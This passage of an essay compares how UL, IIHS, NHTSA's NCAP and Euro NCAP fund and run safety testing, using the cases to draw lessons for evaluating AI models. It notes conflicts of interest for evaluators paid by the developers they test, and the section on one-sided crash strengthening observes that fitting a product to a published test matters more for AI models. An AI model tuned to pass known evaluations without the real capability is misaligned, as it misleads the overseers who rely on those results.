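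The new laboratories could test to the standards that UL had spent decades writing, so a manufacturer could not shop around for an easier standard. It could still look for a laboratory that applied the same standard more leniently. UL also had less reason to pay for better tests, because its competitors could use them too.

UL responded by trying to become faster and easier to deal with. In 2001 it hired Loring Knoblauch, its first president from outside the organization. He cut 2,400 people and hired about 2,500, and by 2004 nearly half the staff had been there less than four years. UL later had to rehire some of the experienced people it had let go. Knoblauch also added 400 customer-service agents, who took over much of the engineers' contact with clients. Losing experienced staff may have made the tests less rigorous, though the engineers may also have become more independent because they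 dealt less with clients.

In 2002 the Washington Post reported criticism that UL was "too close to the companies whose products it tests." Critics had questioned its certification of halogen lamps, sprinklers, smoke detectors and toasters. UL maintains that it retested the products and revised its recommendations to everyone's satisfaction. But consumer advocates had also called UL too close to industry in the 1970s, before it had any officially recognized rivals, so competition cannot fully explain the complaint.

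These complaints do not show that testing became laxer after 1988. A good test would be to send identical faulty products to several laboratories and compare the results, much as researchers later used back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat. Comparing recall rates for similar products with different marks would also help.

### A listed company and two nonprofits

In April 2011 UL's trustees voted to move testing, inspection and certification into a for-profit company, which began operating in 2012. They wanted easier access to capital and more freedom to expand. The nonprofit parent kept the work on standards, research and education, and at first owned all of the company's shares.

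UL later split the nonprofit side in two and committed $1.8 billion to its safety work. Since 2022, UL Research Institutes has done the research and UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE) has written the standards. The for-profit company, renamed UL Solutions that year, listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024.

UL Solutions had revenue of $3.05 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *UL Solutions posts FY 2025 operating income of USD 522.00 million*. Industrial customers brought in $1.34 billion, the consumer business $1.32 billion, and software and advisory work the remaining $390 million or so. Manufacturers still pay after the first test. A company filing reproduced by edgar.tools describes continuing services that customers need to keep using the UL mark.

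UL Solutions has more than 80,000 customers, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), or about $38,000 in revenue per customer. Some accounts are much larger, but losing a client would still hurt UL Solutions far less than it would hurt an AI evaluator that works for three or four developers. Its advisory business is a greater concern, because a tester that also sells advice to a customer has more to lose by failing that customer's products. UL once took pride in staying out of such work.

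Outside shareholders gain when the company attracts more clients or tests more cheaply. UL Solutions (2026) reported that its adjusted profit margin, before interest, taxes and some other costs, rose three percentage points to 25.9% in 2025. Shareholders would lose money if buyers stopped trusting the mark, but the Federal Pacific case suggests that a bad certification can go unnoticed for years.

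UL also has a framework, UL 3115, for assessing products that use AI. If UL Solutions sells these assessments as it sells its other certifications, the product's manufacturer will choose the tester and pay the fee.

Keeping the standards in a nonprofit gives UL a way to pay for new tests that no single client would want to buy. ULSE cites the standard for garage-door openers, which was revised in 1991 to require a second safeguard against trapping people. In its own 2023 analysis, ULSE found that the danger had fallen significantly since then. Governments can also require a UL standard without giving UL the testing work. A 2023 New York City law requires electric bicycles to be certified to UL standards, and the same year the CPSC made UL's revised standard for products with button batteries mandatory.

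## The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety: crash tests paid for by insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit that crash-tests cars, is funded by insurers, as Underwriters Laboratories (UL) was in its early decades. Unlike UL, it never came to depend on manufacturers' fees. IIHS issues ratings rather than certifications, so carmakers can keep selling cars that score badly, but they can't stop it from publishing the scores.

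### Dues, data and William Haddon

Auto insurers and their associations fund IIHS entirely, according to IIHS's *Member groups*. More than 100 companies belong, and IIHS's *Membership* puts their share of American private-car liability premiums at 94%. (Liability insurance pays for the injuries and damage a driver causes to others.) IIHS divides its annual budget among the members in proportion to these premiums. New members pay a fifth of the full rate in their first year and reach the full rate in their fifth. Lucido Data's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety*, which draws on tax filings, lists revenue of $36.3 million for 2023. At that level, a company with 10% of the members' premiums would owe roughly $3.6 million.

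Carmakers can't reduce this income by complaining about a rating, but an insurer can reduce it by leaving, and would still benefit from the safer cars that result from tests the others fund. In its plan for 2025 to 2029, IIHS calls keeping current members the "primary focus" of its work with the insurance industry. Membership also includes access to a claims database that outsiders can't use. IIHS's affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), builds it from the claims of companies that write about 85% of the country's premiums.

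Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959 to fund other groups working on highway safety. In 1969 its board turned it into a research organization under William Haddon Jr., a physician who had been the first federal highway safety chief. The field had concentrated on preventing crashes. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, Haddon wanted to consider every way of reducing losses, including better protection for people once a crash happened. The insurers also told the institute to collect data on the cost of repairing damaged cars, as IIHS recalled on its fiftieth anniversary.

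For the next 25 years IIHS mostly tried to change the law. It says its early tests led to the first federal bumper standard and to rules against fuel leaks in rear crashes, and it lobbied for decades for mandatory airbags. It opened a crash laboratory in Virginia in 1992 and began rating cars there in 1995.

### Testing without the carmaker's consent

For crash tests at its own laboratory, IIHS buys cars from dealers "just like an ordinary consumer," according to IIHS's *About our tests*. It can do this only because the cars are already on sale, so some people will have bought a bad one before its rating appears. IIHS decides what to test and how, rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and publishes the model's name with an account of what went wrong. In October 2025, for example, IIHS reported that too much of the surrounding structure was pushed into the cabin of Toyota's Grand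 Highlander for the car to earn a good rating, even though the dummies' readings did not indicate a higher risk of injury.

Carmakers take part in some of the testing. A carmaker that wants a test outside the regular schedule reimburses IIHS for the car. Carmakers can also submit their own crash tests, so that a new design has a rating they can advertise soon after it goes on sale. In *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), IIHS asks for video, photographs, measurements of how far the structure was pushed into the cabin, and the complete readings from the dummy's sensors.

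IIHS accepts some test results from manufacturers, and how many depends on the company's history with IIHS. Under the 2024 policy, a company redesigning a model that IIHS had already rated could submit its own results for most tests. A company new to IIHS could submit results only for the passenger-side small overlap test, and only after the car had earned a good rating in a driver-side test that IIHS conducted. IIHS accepted no manufacturer's results for headlights or the updated moderate overlap test. It revised the policy in August 2025. The driver-side small overlap rating in IIHS's *2026 Toyota RAV4 Plug-In Hybrid* comes from a crash test that Toyota conducted.

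Examining a crash test file is a weaker check than repeating the crash. IIHS engineers can see whether the video and sensor readings agree, but the manufacturer supplied the car. IIHS also destroys the detailed data once it has settled the rating, so nobody can recheck it if the model later does badly on the road. Manufacturers probably stay honest because IIHS can buy the same model at any time and crash it.

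### Thirty years of harder tests

The first test, in 1995, was the moderate overlap front crash. It imitates two similar cars meeting head-on with 40% of their widths overlapping, each traveling at about 40 miles an hour. NHTSA, which runs the federal government's crash ratings, was already testing full-width crashes, which put more stress on seat belts and airbags. A partial-overlap crash is harder on the car's structure. At first, about half of the vehicles were rated marginal or poor. Nearly all have been rated good since the 2013 model year.

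Several times, IIHS has picked a type of crash that was still killing people and designed a test that most cars failed. Once nearly all of them passed, it retired the test or made it harder. "All of our tests start with real-world crash data," its head of vehicle research said in IIHS's *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests*.

The side test IIHS introduced in 2003 used a moving barrier the size of an SUV, while the government's was the size of a car. About one in five vehicles earned a good rating at first, and eventually 99% did. When IIHS announced a replacement test, it noted that side impacts still accounted for 23% of occupant deaths. The new test, introduced in 2021, uses a heavier, faster barrier that delivers 82% more energy, according to IIHS (2025). In 2022, IIHS added a second dummy, the size of a small woman, behind the driver in the moderate overlap test because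 back-seat protection had fallen behind front-seat protection. The same year, it dropped its roof strength test, which almost every vehicle passed by then and a new federal standard had largely matched.

IIHS can keep making its tests harder because its income doesn't depend on how many cars pass. Its Top Safety Pick award, which began in 2005, lets it raise the standard without inventing a new test each time. In 2009, 94 cars won. The next year IIHS required a good roof rating and only 58 won, but a record 115 qualified for 2012, according to *Tougher IIHS Crash Test Could Mean Fewer Top Safety Picks* (2012). FenderBender's *Higher Standards Mean Fewer Crash Test Winners* reported that the requirements became stricter again in 2025 and that the year began with 48 winners. By December there were 84 across the two levels of the award.

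Some of that increase came from models IIHS had not tested before, but some carmakers also changed cars already in production. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Hyundai's Elantra qualified only if built after October 2024, and Kia's K4 only if built after January 2025, because the companies had improved protection for people in the back seat. Toyota replaced the headlights on one version of its bZ4X. For 2026, even the lower award requires good ratings in all three crash tests, according to CBT News.

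### The small overlap crash

By about 2010 most new cars did well in the moderate overlap test, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. In many of these crashes, only the front corner of the car hit something, such as a tree, a pole or another car's corner. In 2012 IIHS introduced a test for this, in which a car traveling at 40 miles an hour hits a rigid, five-foot-tall barrier, with only 25% of the car's width overlapping the barrier.

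In a small overlap crash, the barrier misses the main energy-absorbing parts of a car's front end, which lie nearer the middle. A 2014 study cited in Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference* explained that because the barrier does not strike the frame rail directly, the cabin and other structures have to handle most of the energy. The force goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the firewall (the panel in front of the driver's feet). The driver moves sideways as well as forward, which makes it harder for the belt and front airbag to protect them.

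IIHS started with 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 earned good ratings, and the Infiniti G was acceptable. Insurance Journal's *Luxury Cars Lag in Frontal Crash Safety* (2012) listed the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, the Audi A4 and two Lexus models among those rated poor. In 2013, 11 of 13 small SUVs earned marginal or poor ratings.

Mercedes-Benz replied that it had full confidence in the C-Class and "less confidence in any test that doesn't reflect that," according to Torque News' *New crash test reveals many luxury cars once rated tops* (2012). Toyota, whose RAV4 was among the SUVs rated poor, pointed out that IIHS periodically develops more severe or specialized tests that go beyond federal requirements, but going beyond those requirements is the reason for having a separate rating. IIHS defended the test on the grounds that small overlap crashes made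 up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed people in the front seats, and Mercedes-Benz's statement offered no evidence against that figure.

Toyota also said it was working on a better score. *2013 Toyota RAV4 Poor in Small Overlap Test* noted that the RAV4 kept its basic Top Safety Pick despite the rating, because that award still depended on the older tests. A good score was still valuable. For *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*, Cicchino (2012) interviewed managers at 206 of the 314 American Volvo dealerships within about three weeks of the first results, and 49% reported more interest from customers. The survey measured dealers' impressions rather than sales, and IIHS ran it itself. But manufacturers acted as though the ratings mattered. By mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly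 three-quarters of those vehicles then earned good ratings.

### Cars strengthened on one side

IIHS had always crashed the driver's side, since every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. In 2016 its engineers tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good small overlap ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor.

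Toyota had redesigned the RAV4 after its poor result in 2013, and the new version had earned a good rating, according to Torque News. On the passenger's side, the barrier pushed the structure up to 13 inches farther into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door came open. The Nissan Rogue had 10 inches more intrusion, and its door hinge pillar tore off. With their bumper covers removed, both vehicles looked different on the left and right. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also held up much worse on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) suggests their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on one side only.

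The engineers also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs and found little difference from the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run that test too, with the driver on the right, so a company selling the same model worldwide had to strengthen both sides, but only IIHS used the small overlap test.

This was very different from what Federal Pacific did to get UL's label, because the driver's side of the RAV4 really was stronger and Toyota had hidden nothing. IIHS had even encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. It is still fair to call the result gaming, because the companies improved what IIHS measured and left front-seat passengers, who were equally exposed, with less protection. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, though one-sided designs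 can account for only an unknown fraction of those deaths.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, five years after the original test. Since 2024 it has combined the two tests into one rating, set by the lower result. It could have prevented the problem by choosing the side at random from the start, though protection for drivers would have improved more slowly. IIHS publishes its procedures, scoring rules and drawings of its barriers, so manufacturers know exactly how their cars will be tested. This matters less for cars than for AI models, since a car strengthened for a known crash will protect its driver in many similar ones.

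### Do fewer people die in better-rated cars?

Researchers have mostly answered this by comparing death rates in cars with different ratings. These comparisons are difficult because the cars also differ in age, weight, equipment and who drives them.

Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, avoided part of this problem by comparing the two drivers in crashes between rated cars. In head-on crashes, the odds of death were 74% lower for the driver of a car rated good in the moderate overlap test than for the driver of one rated poor. The sample was small, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 28% to 91%. Across all two-vehicle crashes, the odds were 34% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. IIHS now puts the reduction at 46% for head-on crashes between similar vehicles.

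The evidence on the side test is stronger. Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, divided the number of drivers killed in left-side crashes from 2000 to 2009 by the number involved in such crashes. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, and included only vehicles with side airbags for the head and torso, so that the airbags alone could not explain the result. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 64% for vehicles rated acceptable and 49% for those rated marginal.

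Vehicles with better side ratings also had lower death rates in most other kinds of crash. Teoh and Lund took this as a sign that a strong cabin helps in crashes from any direction. It may equally mean that these vehicles were better in ways the side test doesn't measure, or had more careful owners, in which case those differences explain some of the 70%.

The benefit is much smaller for the small overlap test. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after similar adjustments. That figure covers all frontal crashes, though, and the test addresses only some of them.

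IIHS employees did all three of these studies. In *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?* (2007), Harless and Hoffer, two economists at Virginia Commonwealth University, instead compared versions of the same model that had received different ratings over the years, reasoning that one model attracts much the same drivers throughout. Better frontal ratings went with fewer deaths in passenger cars but not in trucks. Trucks with the worst rating had lower death rates on average than those with the best, according to *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007). Harless and Hoffer urged caution about the result for IIHS ratings, because few models had gone through the IIHS test twice.

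Outside researchers have found less evidence that good side ratings protect people in the back. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no connection between side ratings and whether adults in the rear seat survived a fatal crash on their side of the car. In good-rated vehicles 58% died, compared with 55% in poor-rated ones, but only 172 people in the study were in rated vehicles. A second study, *Side impact motor vehicle crashes*, had 411 and also found no steady trend. These samples are too small to overturn Teoh and Lund's result, which also held for passengers seated next to the doors.

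In June 2026 IIHS put a number on its whole program. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated that better performance in five tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. For each test and year they calculated

*lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) ÷ (1 − E × G)*

where *D* is the number of deaths in the relevant kind of crash, *E* is the fraction by which a good rating lowers the death rate, *G* is the share of rated vehicles on the road with a good rating that year, and *G₀* is the share at the start. Take an invented year with 1,000 deaths, in which a good rating lowers the death rate by 40% and the share of good vehicles has risen from 20% to 90%. With no good vehicles at all there would have been about 1,560 deaths, and with the original 20% about 1,440. The formula therefore gives about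 440 lives saved.

Holding the share at *G₀* assumes that without IIHS no more cars would have reached a good rating. That is hard to believe, because carmakers were also responding to federal rules, government ratings and competitors. Schumacher and colleagues counted only vehicles that already had certain federally promoted features. They also argue that carmakers had already had time to respond to the government's comparable ratings, which began years before IIHS's, and that a good score in the roof test required more than the new federal standard did. NHTSA was more cautious in its 2024 study of safety technology, crediting neither rating program with saving lives after the first few years of the government program because it had already counted the improvements elsewhere.

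The values of *E* are also rougher than those in the earlier studies, because they are not adjusted for the driver's age and sex or the vehicle's weight. Schumacher and colleagues reply that most of them are close to the earlier, adjusted figures. But just over half of the estimated lives saved are attributed to the moderate overlap test, for which the closest earlier figure is Farmer's 34%, the one that could have been due to chance. IIHS has very likely saved many thousands of people, but 48,352 is better read as the most lives that the improvement in ratings could explain on these assumptions than as a count of lives saved because of IIHS.

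### Where insurers' interests part from the public's

An insurer saves money when its customers have fewer and milder crashes. It also saves when they do less harm to people outside their cars, because dues and much of the claims bill come from liability insurance. A car insurer may have to pay when a customer hits a pedestrian, whereas Hartford's boiler policies gave it no reason to look for dangers to people it didn't cover. IIHS has rated systems that brake for pedestrians since 2019, and has published research showing that vehicles with tall, blunt fronts are more likely to kill the people they hit.

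However, a death can cost an insurer little. The federal Department of Transportation valued preventing one at $13.7 million in 2024. If a policy pays at most $100,000 per victim, the insurer bears less than 1% of that, and when drivers cause crashes that kill only themselves, their liability insurance pays nothing for the death. An institute that aimed only to reduce its members' claims would spend much of its time on bumper damage and neck pain.

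IIHS spends some of its money on testing related to insurance claims. From 1992 to 2010 it ran low-speed crash tests to measure repair costs, and its member insurers still use the results to check whether a claimed injury fits the damage to the car. That helps them reject fraudulent claims, though perhaps they also reject some honest ones. IIHS began rating head restraints in 1995 because neck injuries are the most common injury claim. It gave the same reason for a new whiplash test in which only four of 18 small SUVs earned good ratings, as Auto Dealer Today reported. It also rates systems that prevent parking bumps because those are among the most common claims, but only "as time permits" because it says its main mission is saving lives.

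None of this hurts the public much, since drivers pay for repairs through their premiums. The insurers' interests would conflict with the public's if the tests rewarded designs that were cheaper to repair but protected people less. The main front and side crash tests since 1995 don't do this. Their scores depend on whether the cabin holds and what happens to the dummy, so a car that is wrecked in the test can still earn a good rating.

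Insurers' interest in safer cars is less certain over the long run, because premiums eventually fall along with claims. Suppose insurers charge $105 for every $100 of expected claims. If safer cars cut claims to $80 and premiums stay the same for a year, profit rises from $5 to $25. Once competition brings premiums down to $84, profit is only $4, less than before. Insurers as a group might then prefer more crashes and higher premiums, but their conduct gives little sign of it. They took their campaign for airbags as far as the Supreme Court, and HLDI publicized electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, after finding that it reduced collision losses by 15% to 17%. Each company is also better off if its own customers crash less than it expected when it set its prices, whatever happens to the industry later.

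Carmakers, not insurers, pay for the stronger steel and extra airbags, and they pass the cost on to buyers. IIHS (2026) claims a nearly 900-fold return by dividing $538 billion, its estimate of the value of the lives saved, by the $600 million that insurers contributed. If the improvements had added $500 to the cost of each of 15 million new vehicles a year (both figures are only illustrative), buyers would have paid $195 billion over the 26 years, and the return would be less than threefold. That would still be a good bargain, but because insurers don't pay for the safety features, they have a reason to ask for ones that buyers might not think worth the price.

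## Government and consortium crash ratings: the US program and Euro NCAP

The US government's taxpayer-funded New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) was crash-testing cars for the public well before IIHS published its first ratings in 1995. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which also sets the legal minimum standards for cars, runs the program. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), modeled partly on the American program, published its first results in 1997. Governments, motoring clubs, consumer organizations and insurers run it, and carmakers often pay for tests of their own cars. Even so, Euro NCAP has tightened its criteria much more often than the American program has.

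### Taxpayers' money and five stars

In 1972 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to tell buyers how well different cars protect their occupants. NHTSA, the department's highway safety agency, began crash-testing 1979 models in 1978. The department alone funded the program, and GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), requested by a Senate committee, put the program's 2004 budget at $7.7 million, which covered 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests.

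NHTSA chooses models that it expects to sell well, along with those with a new structure or better safety equipment. Like IIHS, it buys its cars from dealers. It buys the basic version and sends it to a contractor to crash. Ratings carry over from year to year if the car doesn't change. In 2005, the ratings covered about 85% of new vehicles sold.

In the original test, a car hit a rigid wall at 35 miles an hour, 5 miles an hour faster than the legal standard required. The extra speed meant the crash released 36% more energy. NHTSA at first published the dummies' injury readings as numbers. Congress's appropriations committees asked for something buyers could understand, so NHTSA tried several formats on focus groups in 1993 and settled on a scale of one to five stars.

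Each star stood for a range of risk. For the frontal test, NHTSA converted the dummy's readings into the chance of a serious head injury and the chance of a serious chest injury, then combined them:

*P = P(head) + P(chest) − P(head) × P(chest)*

A combined injury risk of 10% or less earned five stars, and 11% to 20% earned four. A hypothetical car with an 8% risk of head injury and a 5% risk of chest injury has a combined risk of 12.6%, so it gets four stars. If a better seat belt cuts the chest risk to 1%, the combined risk falls to 8.9% and the car gets five. Further safety improvements would not earn the car any more stars.

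### Star inflation

By 2004 the average car earned between 4.3 and 4.6 stars, depending on the test and the seat. Of the 67 crash tests NHTSA ran that year, more than 95% produced four or five stars. GAO warned that the program gave carmakers little reason to improve and did little to help buyers choose a car.

High scores also hid some real differences between vehicles. IIHS had given 27 vehicles its lowest rating in its new side test, mostly because they lacked side airbags. NHTSA gave 21 of the same vehicles four or five stars for side protection. NHTSA's test used a lower barrier, and its side rating excluded head injuries, though the agency reported very high head readings separately. NHTSA had also decided to phase in a legal standard for frontal crashes at 35 miles an hour from September 2007, which would leave its frontal rating test no harder than the legal minimum.

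NHTSA announced a full review in January 2007 and introduced tougher ratings with the 2011 models. *New NHTSA Safety Ratings Released* (2010) listed the first 33 results. Only two models earned five stars overall, but 28 earned four, and 26 still had five stars in the side tests. The change had moved many cars down a star but did little to spread them out. *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish* (Kulisch, 2019) reported that by 2019, 98% of tested vehicles were getting four or five stars again.

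NHTSA's additions to the program after 2011 were mostly checkmarks beside the stars, showing that a car had a recommended technology such as automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) reports that about 6% of vehicles met its criteria for forward collision warning in 2011 and 92% did in 2023. The checkmarks may have contributed to that rise, but cheaper sensors and pressure from IIHS, which also rates these systems, must account for some of it.

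### The changes due in 2026

Congress intervened again in 2021 and told NHTSA to start rating how well cars protect pedestrians. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) adopted most of Euro NCAP's methods for these ratings, including its injury limits. A second decision added pedestrian automatic braking, lane keeping, blind spot warning and blind spot intervention, and made the existing braking test harder. Both decisions were to take effect with 2026 models.

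In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers and their suppliers, asked for a delay of at least a year. It pointed out that NHTSA had not published the procedures for the pedestrian test, so carmakers could not tell whether their cars would pass. In September NHTSA postponed the changes until the 2027 models, but still gave early credit to 2026 models that passed the driver-assistance tests. A late version of the Tesla Model Y was the first to pass all four new tests, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*.

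NHTSA released its first pedestrian safety results on September 18, 2026. *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* lists 102 models from 10 manufacturers that met the criteria. A car passes or fails, or its page shows that results are pending or that the company submitted none. Carmakers declare that their own cars pass these newer assessments, and NHTSA's contract laboratories also run tests. Public money pays for the program, but carmakers supply much of the evidence for its newest parts.

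The alliance disliked the pass-or-fail format because it gives a carmaker no credit for partial improvement and doesn't show buyers which of two passing cars is better. NHTSA agreed that comparative ratings would be useful but didn't want to wait for them. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* describes a 2026 proposal that would delay the planned crash-avoidance rating by one year and the updated crash-protection and overall ratings by two. The 2027 models are still rated on the basic star scale that produced the 98%.

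### Procedure, budget and lobbying

Before NHTSA changes its ratings, it publishes a proposal, collects comments and answers them, much as it would for a change to the law. It has also had a policy of revising the legal standards first and the ratings afterward, though GAO noted that no law required this order. The policy was bound to slow the ratings down, because they had to wait for changes to the legal minimum they were meant to exceed. These procedures are probably the largest cause of the long gaps between updates, and some of them were NHTSA's own choice.

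The budget is a weaker explanation. Money limits how many cars NHTSA can crash, but the program already covered most of the market in 2005, and the vehicles it listed for 2024 made up about 86% of the new fleet, according to Contract Laboratory (2024). NHTSA could afford to keep running an old test on which cars were earning five stars. Developing a new test costs more, and in 2025 NHTSA still had to finish its trial runs, two databases and the web pages for the new results. More staff might have helped with that work.

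Lobbying clearly contributed to the latest delay, since NHTSA granted what the alliance had asked for. But the alliance was right about the missing procedures, and the delay was for one year, while more than a decade passed between the 2011 upgrade and the 2024 decisions. Carmakers may have slowed the work during that decade too, but the 2025 letter isn't evidence of that. In 2026 they again asked for more time, and NHTSA announced that they would get 30 more days to comment on a proposal to add rear automatic braking.

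Congress has been the most reliable source of pressure in the other direction. It ordered the original program, prompted the star scale, in 2000 required a driving test for rollovers, commissioned the study that led to the 2011 upgrade, and required the pedestrian ratings. A taxpayer-funded tester can get help from its funder, but only when legislators happen to take an interest.

### The first European results

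Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, on February 4, 1997. Each car could earn up to four stars for protecting adults. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. The Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Opel Corsa and Renault Clio earned two, and the Rover 100 earned one.

Carmakers attacked the tests, saying that no car could earn four stars and that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass. This account comes from *20 years of Euro NCAP* by The AA, a British motoring club and one of Euro NCAP's founders. Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997).

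The industry made a similar argument after Euro NCAP added a fifth star. After the Renault Laguna earned five stars in 2001, critics suggested that the requirements were too severe for a very small car. The European Commission's *Car safety* records that the Renault Modus, a very small car, earned five stars in November 2004.

In the Rover 100's frontal crash, the readings for the dummy's head and both knees failed the criteria, though Euro NCAP (1997) added that a little improvement would have earned the car a second star. Rover instead withdrew it from sale soon afterward. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* attributes the withdrawal to the number of buyers the result had put off. The car was already old, so Rover may have had other reasons not to spend money on it. Even so, a one-star rating could hurt a carmaker without an American or European regulator banning the car.

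### Members, sponsors and carmakers' money

Euro NCAP's founders included the British, Swedish and Dutch governments, the AA and the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs. By 2005 the members also included the governments of France, Germany and Catalonia, the German motoring club ADAC, a federation of consumer organizations and Thatcham, a research center that British insurers fund. Austria and a research unit of the German insurers joined later. Sixteen public and private organizations now support the program, according to its secretary general in *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment* (van Ratingen, 2025).

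According to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*, each member must sponsor the testing of at least one car a year and usually picks a model that matters in its own market. The sponsor pays for the tests, the assessment and the publication of the result. A small country's ministry therefore has the same minimum obligation as a motoring club with millions of members, although either may sponsor more.

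If sixteen members had each sponsored only the minimum of one car in 2025, they would have covered about 15% of the 108 cars Euro NCAP assessed that year. Members sponsor more than that, but carmakers also pay for tests, and Euro NCAP's published rules don't limit the share carmakers fund.

Carmakers contributed money partly by paying for optional tests. The Volvo S70 had earned three stars in 1998. When Euro NCAP decided to add a side-impact pole test, Volvo commissioned one to show that the car's head-protecting airbag worked. The airbag did work, and the 1999 model got four stars, according to Euro NCAP. For years afterward, the pole test remained optional, and manufacturers paid for it.

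Carmakers now sponsor whole assessments, mainly because they want a rating to advertise when a model goes on sale. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) lets a member, a manufacturer or an outside organization nominate a model. A manufacturer that is about to replace a car nominated by a member can take over the nomination if it wants Euro NCAP to test the new version. The secretariat can split the cost between a manufacturer and a member.

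### Can a carmaker buy stars?

The objection to this arrangement is that a carmaker paying for its own test also decides when to have the car tested and normally chooses the laboratory from an approved list. A laboratory with a reputation for bad results might get fewer of that company's cars. Euro NCAP would also have to find a lot of money elsewhere if carmakers stopped sponsoring tests.

Euro NCAP's rules deal with much of this. It applies the same published criteria whoever pays, and it decides whether to obtain the cars from a dealer, from a factory or by random selection from production. The manufacturer identifies its best-selling version but can't use sponsorship to substitute a safer one. It also can't keep a car unrated for long, because a Euro NCAP member may take over the sponsorship and have the car tested if no result has appeared six months after the first cars are registered.

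A carmaker might instead supply a specially prepared car. If inspectors find prototype parts, Euro NCAP requires a new test at the manufacturer's expense. If the company won't pay, Euro NCAP can fund the test itself and publish what it found. It will also use stricter methods to choose test cars from that company's next two models, at least a month after customers start receiving them.

The rule on laboratories is less convincing. A brand can't use the same laboratory more than three times in a row, which should keep any laboratory from depending on one brand. But the rule applies to brands rather than companies, so a group with five brands could still send 15 cars in a row to one laboratory. Euro NCAP has the final say over the choice of laboratory and could intervene, but the rules don't require it to.

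A manufacturer may also pay for a retest if its car performs unexpectedly badly, provided it finds the cause, changes production and fixes the cars it has already sold. Drivers benefit from the repair, but the new result replaces the old one, so a buyer who looks up the rating may not learn how the car did at first. Euro NCAP did publicize one such problem in 2025, when a seat latch failed in a test of the MG 3. The company redesigned the part and took action on cars already sold.

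Euro NCAP treats a car somewhat differently depending on who sponsors the test. If a member sponsors it, a manufacturer that doesn't supply the required data gets no points for that part of the assessment. If the manufacturer sponsors it, testing cannot begin until the data arrive. The rules also seem inconsistent about cancellation. They first prohibit a sponsor from cancelling a formal agreement, then allow it to withdraw and permit Euro NCAP to bill it for the costs so far.

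Euro NCAP's president since 2024, Céline Vallaude, comes from UTAC, a French vehicle-testing company, and sits on the board for the French ministry, according to Euro NCAP's *Year in Numbers 2024*. Knowing how to run crash tests is useful on that board, but testing companies also gain from more testing, including the tests that carmakers buy, so this is another interest to consider.

None of this shows that carmakers have bought better ratings. One way to check would be to buy some of the sponsored models anonymously a year later and crash them at a different laboratory. If the results matched, the criticism would be much weaker. Comparing the ratings of sponsored cars with those of other cars would not settle the question, because a company is more likely to pay for a test that it expects to go well.

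### Announcing harder tests in advance

Euro NCAP updates its requirements every three years. It also published roadmaps in 2010, 2014, 2017 and 2022 describing what it intended to reward several years ahead. Carmakers need years to redesign a car, so a harder test announced shortly before it starts mostly penalizes designs they can no longer change. In 2005, some manufacturers complained to GAO that Euro NCAP and its Australian counterpart had changed certain scoring items with only six months' notice.

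The 2022 roadmap, *Vision 2030*, led to the protocol that took effect in January 2026. The detailed rules, which Euro NCAP published in 2025, divide the score among four stages of a crash. Protection during the crash counts for half. Safe driving, which includes monitoring whether the driver is paying attention, and avoiding the crash each count for a fifth. The remaining tenth is for what happens afterward, such as whether rescuers can open the doors.

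The new protocol also makes it harder to design a car for one exact test. Besides the physical frontal crashes, carmakers must submit computer simulations at three speeds with dummies representing a small woman, an average man and a large man. Euro NCAP checks the simulations against real crashes. It also varies the conditions in its automatic braking tests to see whether a system still works when, for example, the car would only clip the obstacle. To check whether cars read speed limits correctly, it drives 2,000 kilometers on public roads in several countries. Varied tests like these might have exposed the one-sided strengthening that IIHS found in small SUVs, if they had covered the same type of crash.

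In November 2025, before the new rules had started, van Ratingen was already describing the next revision, planned for 2029. A carmaker that persuades Euro NCAP to drop one change therefore faces another in three years. In the American program, a one-year delay can add to a wait that is already longer than ten years.

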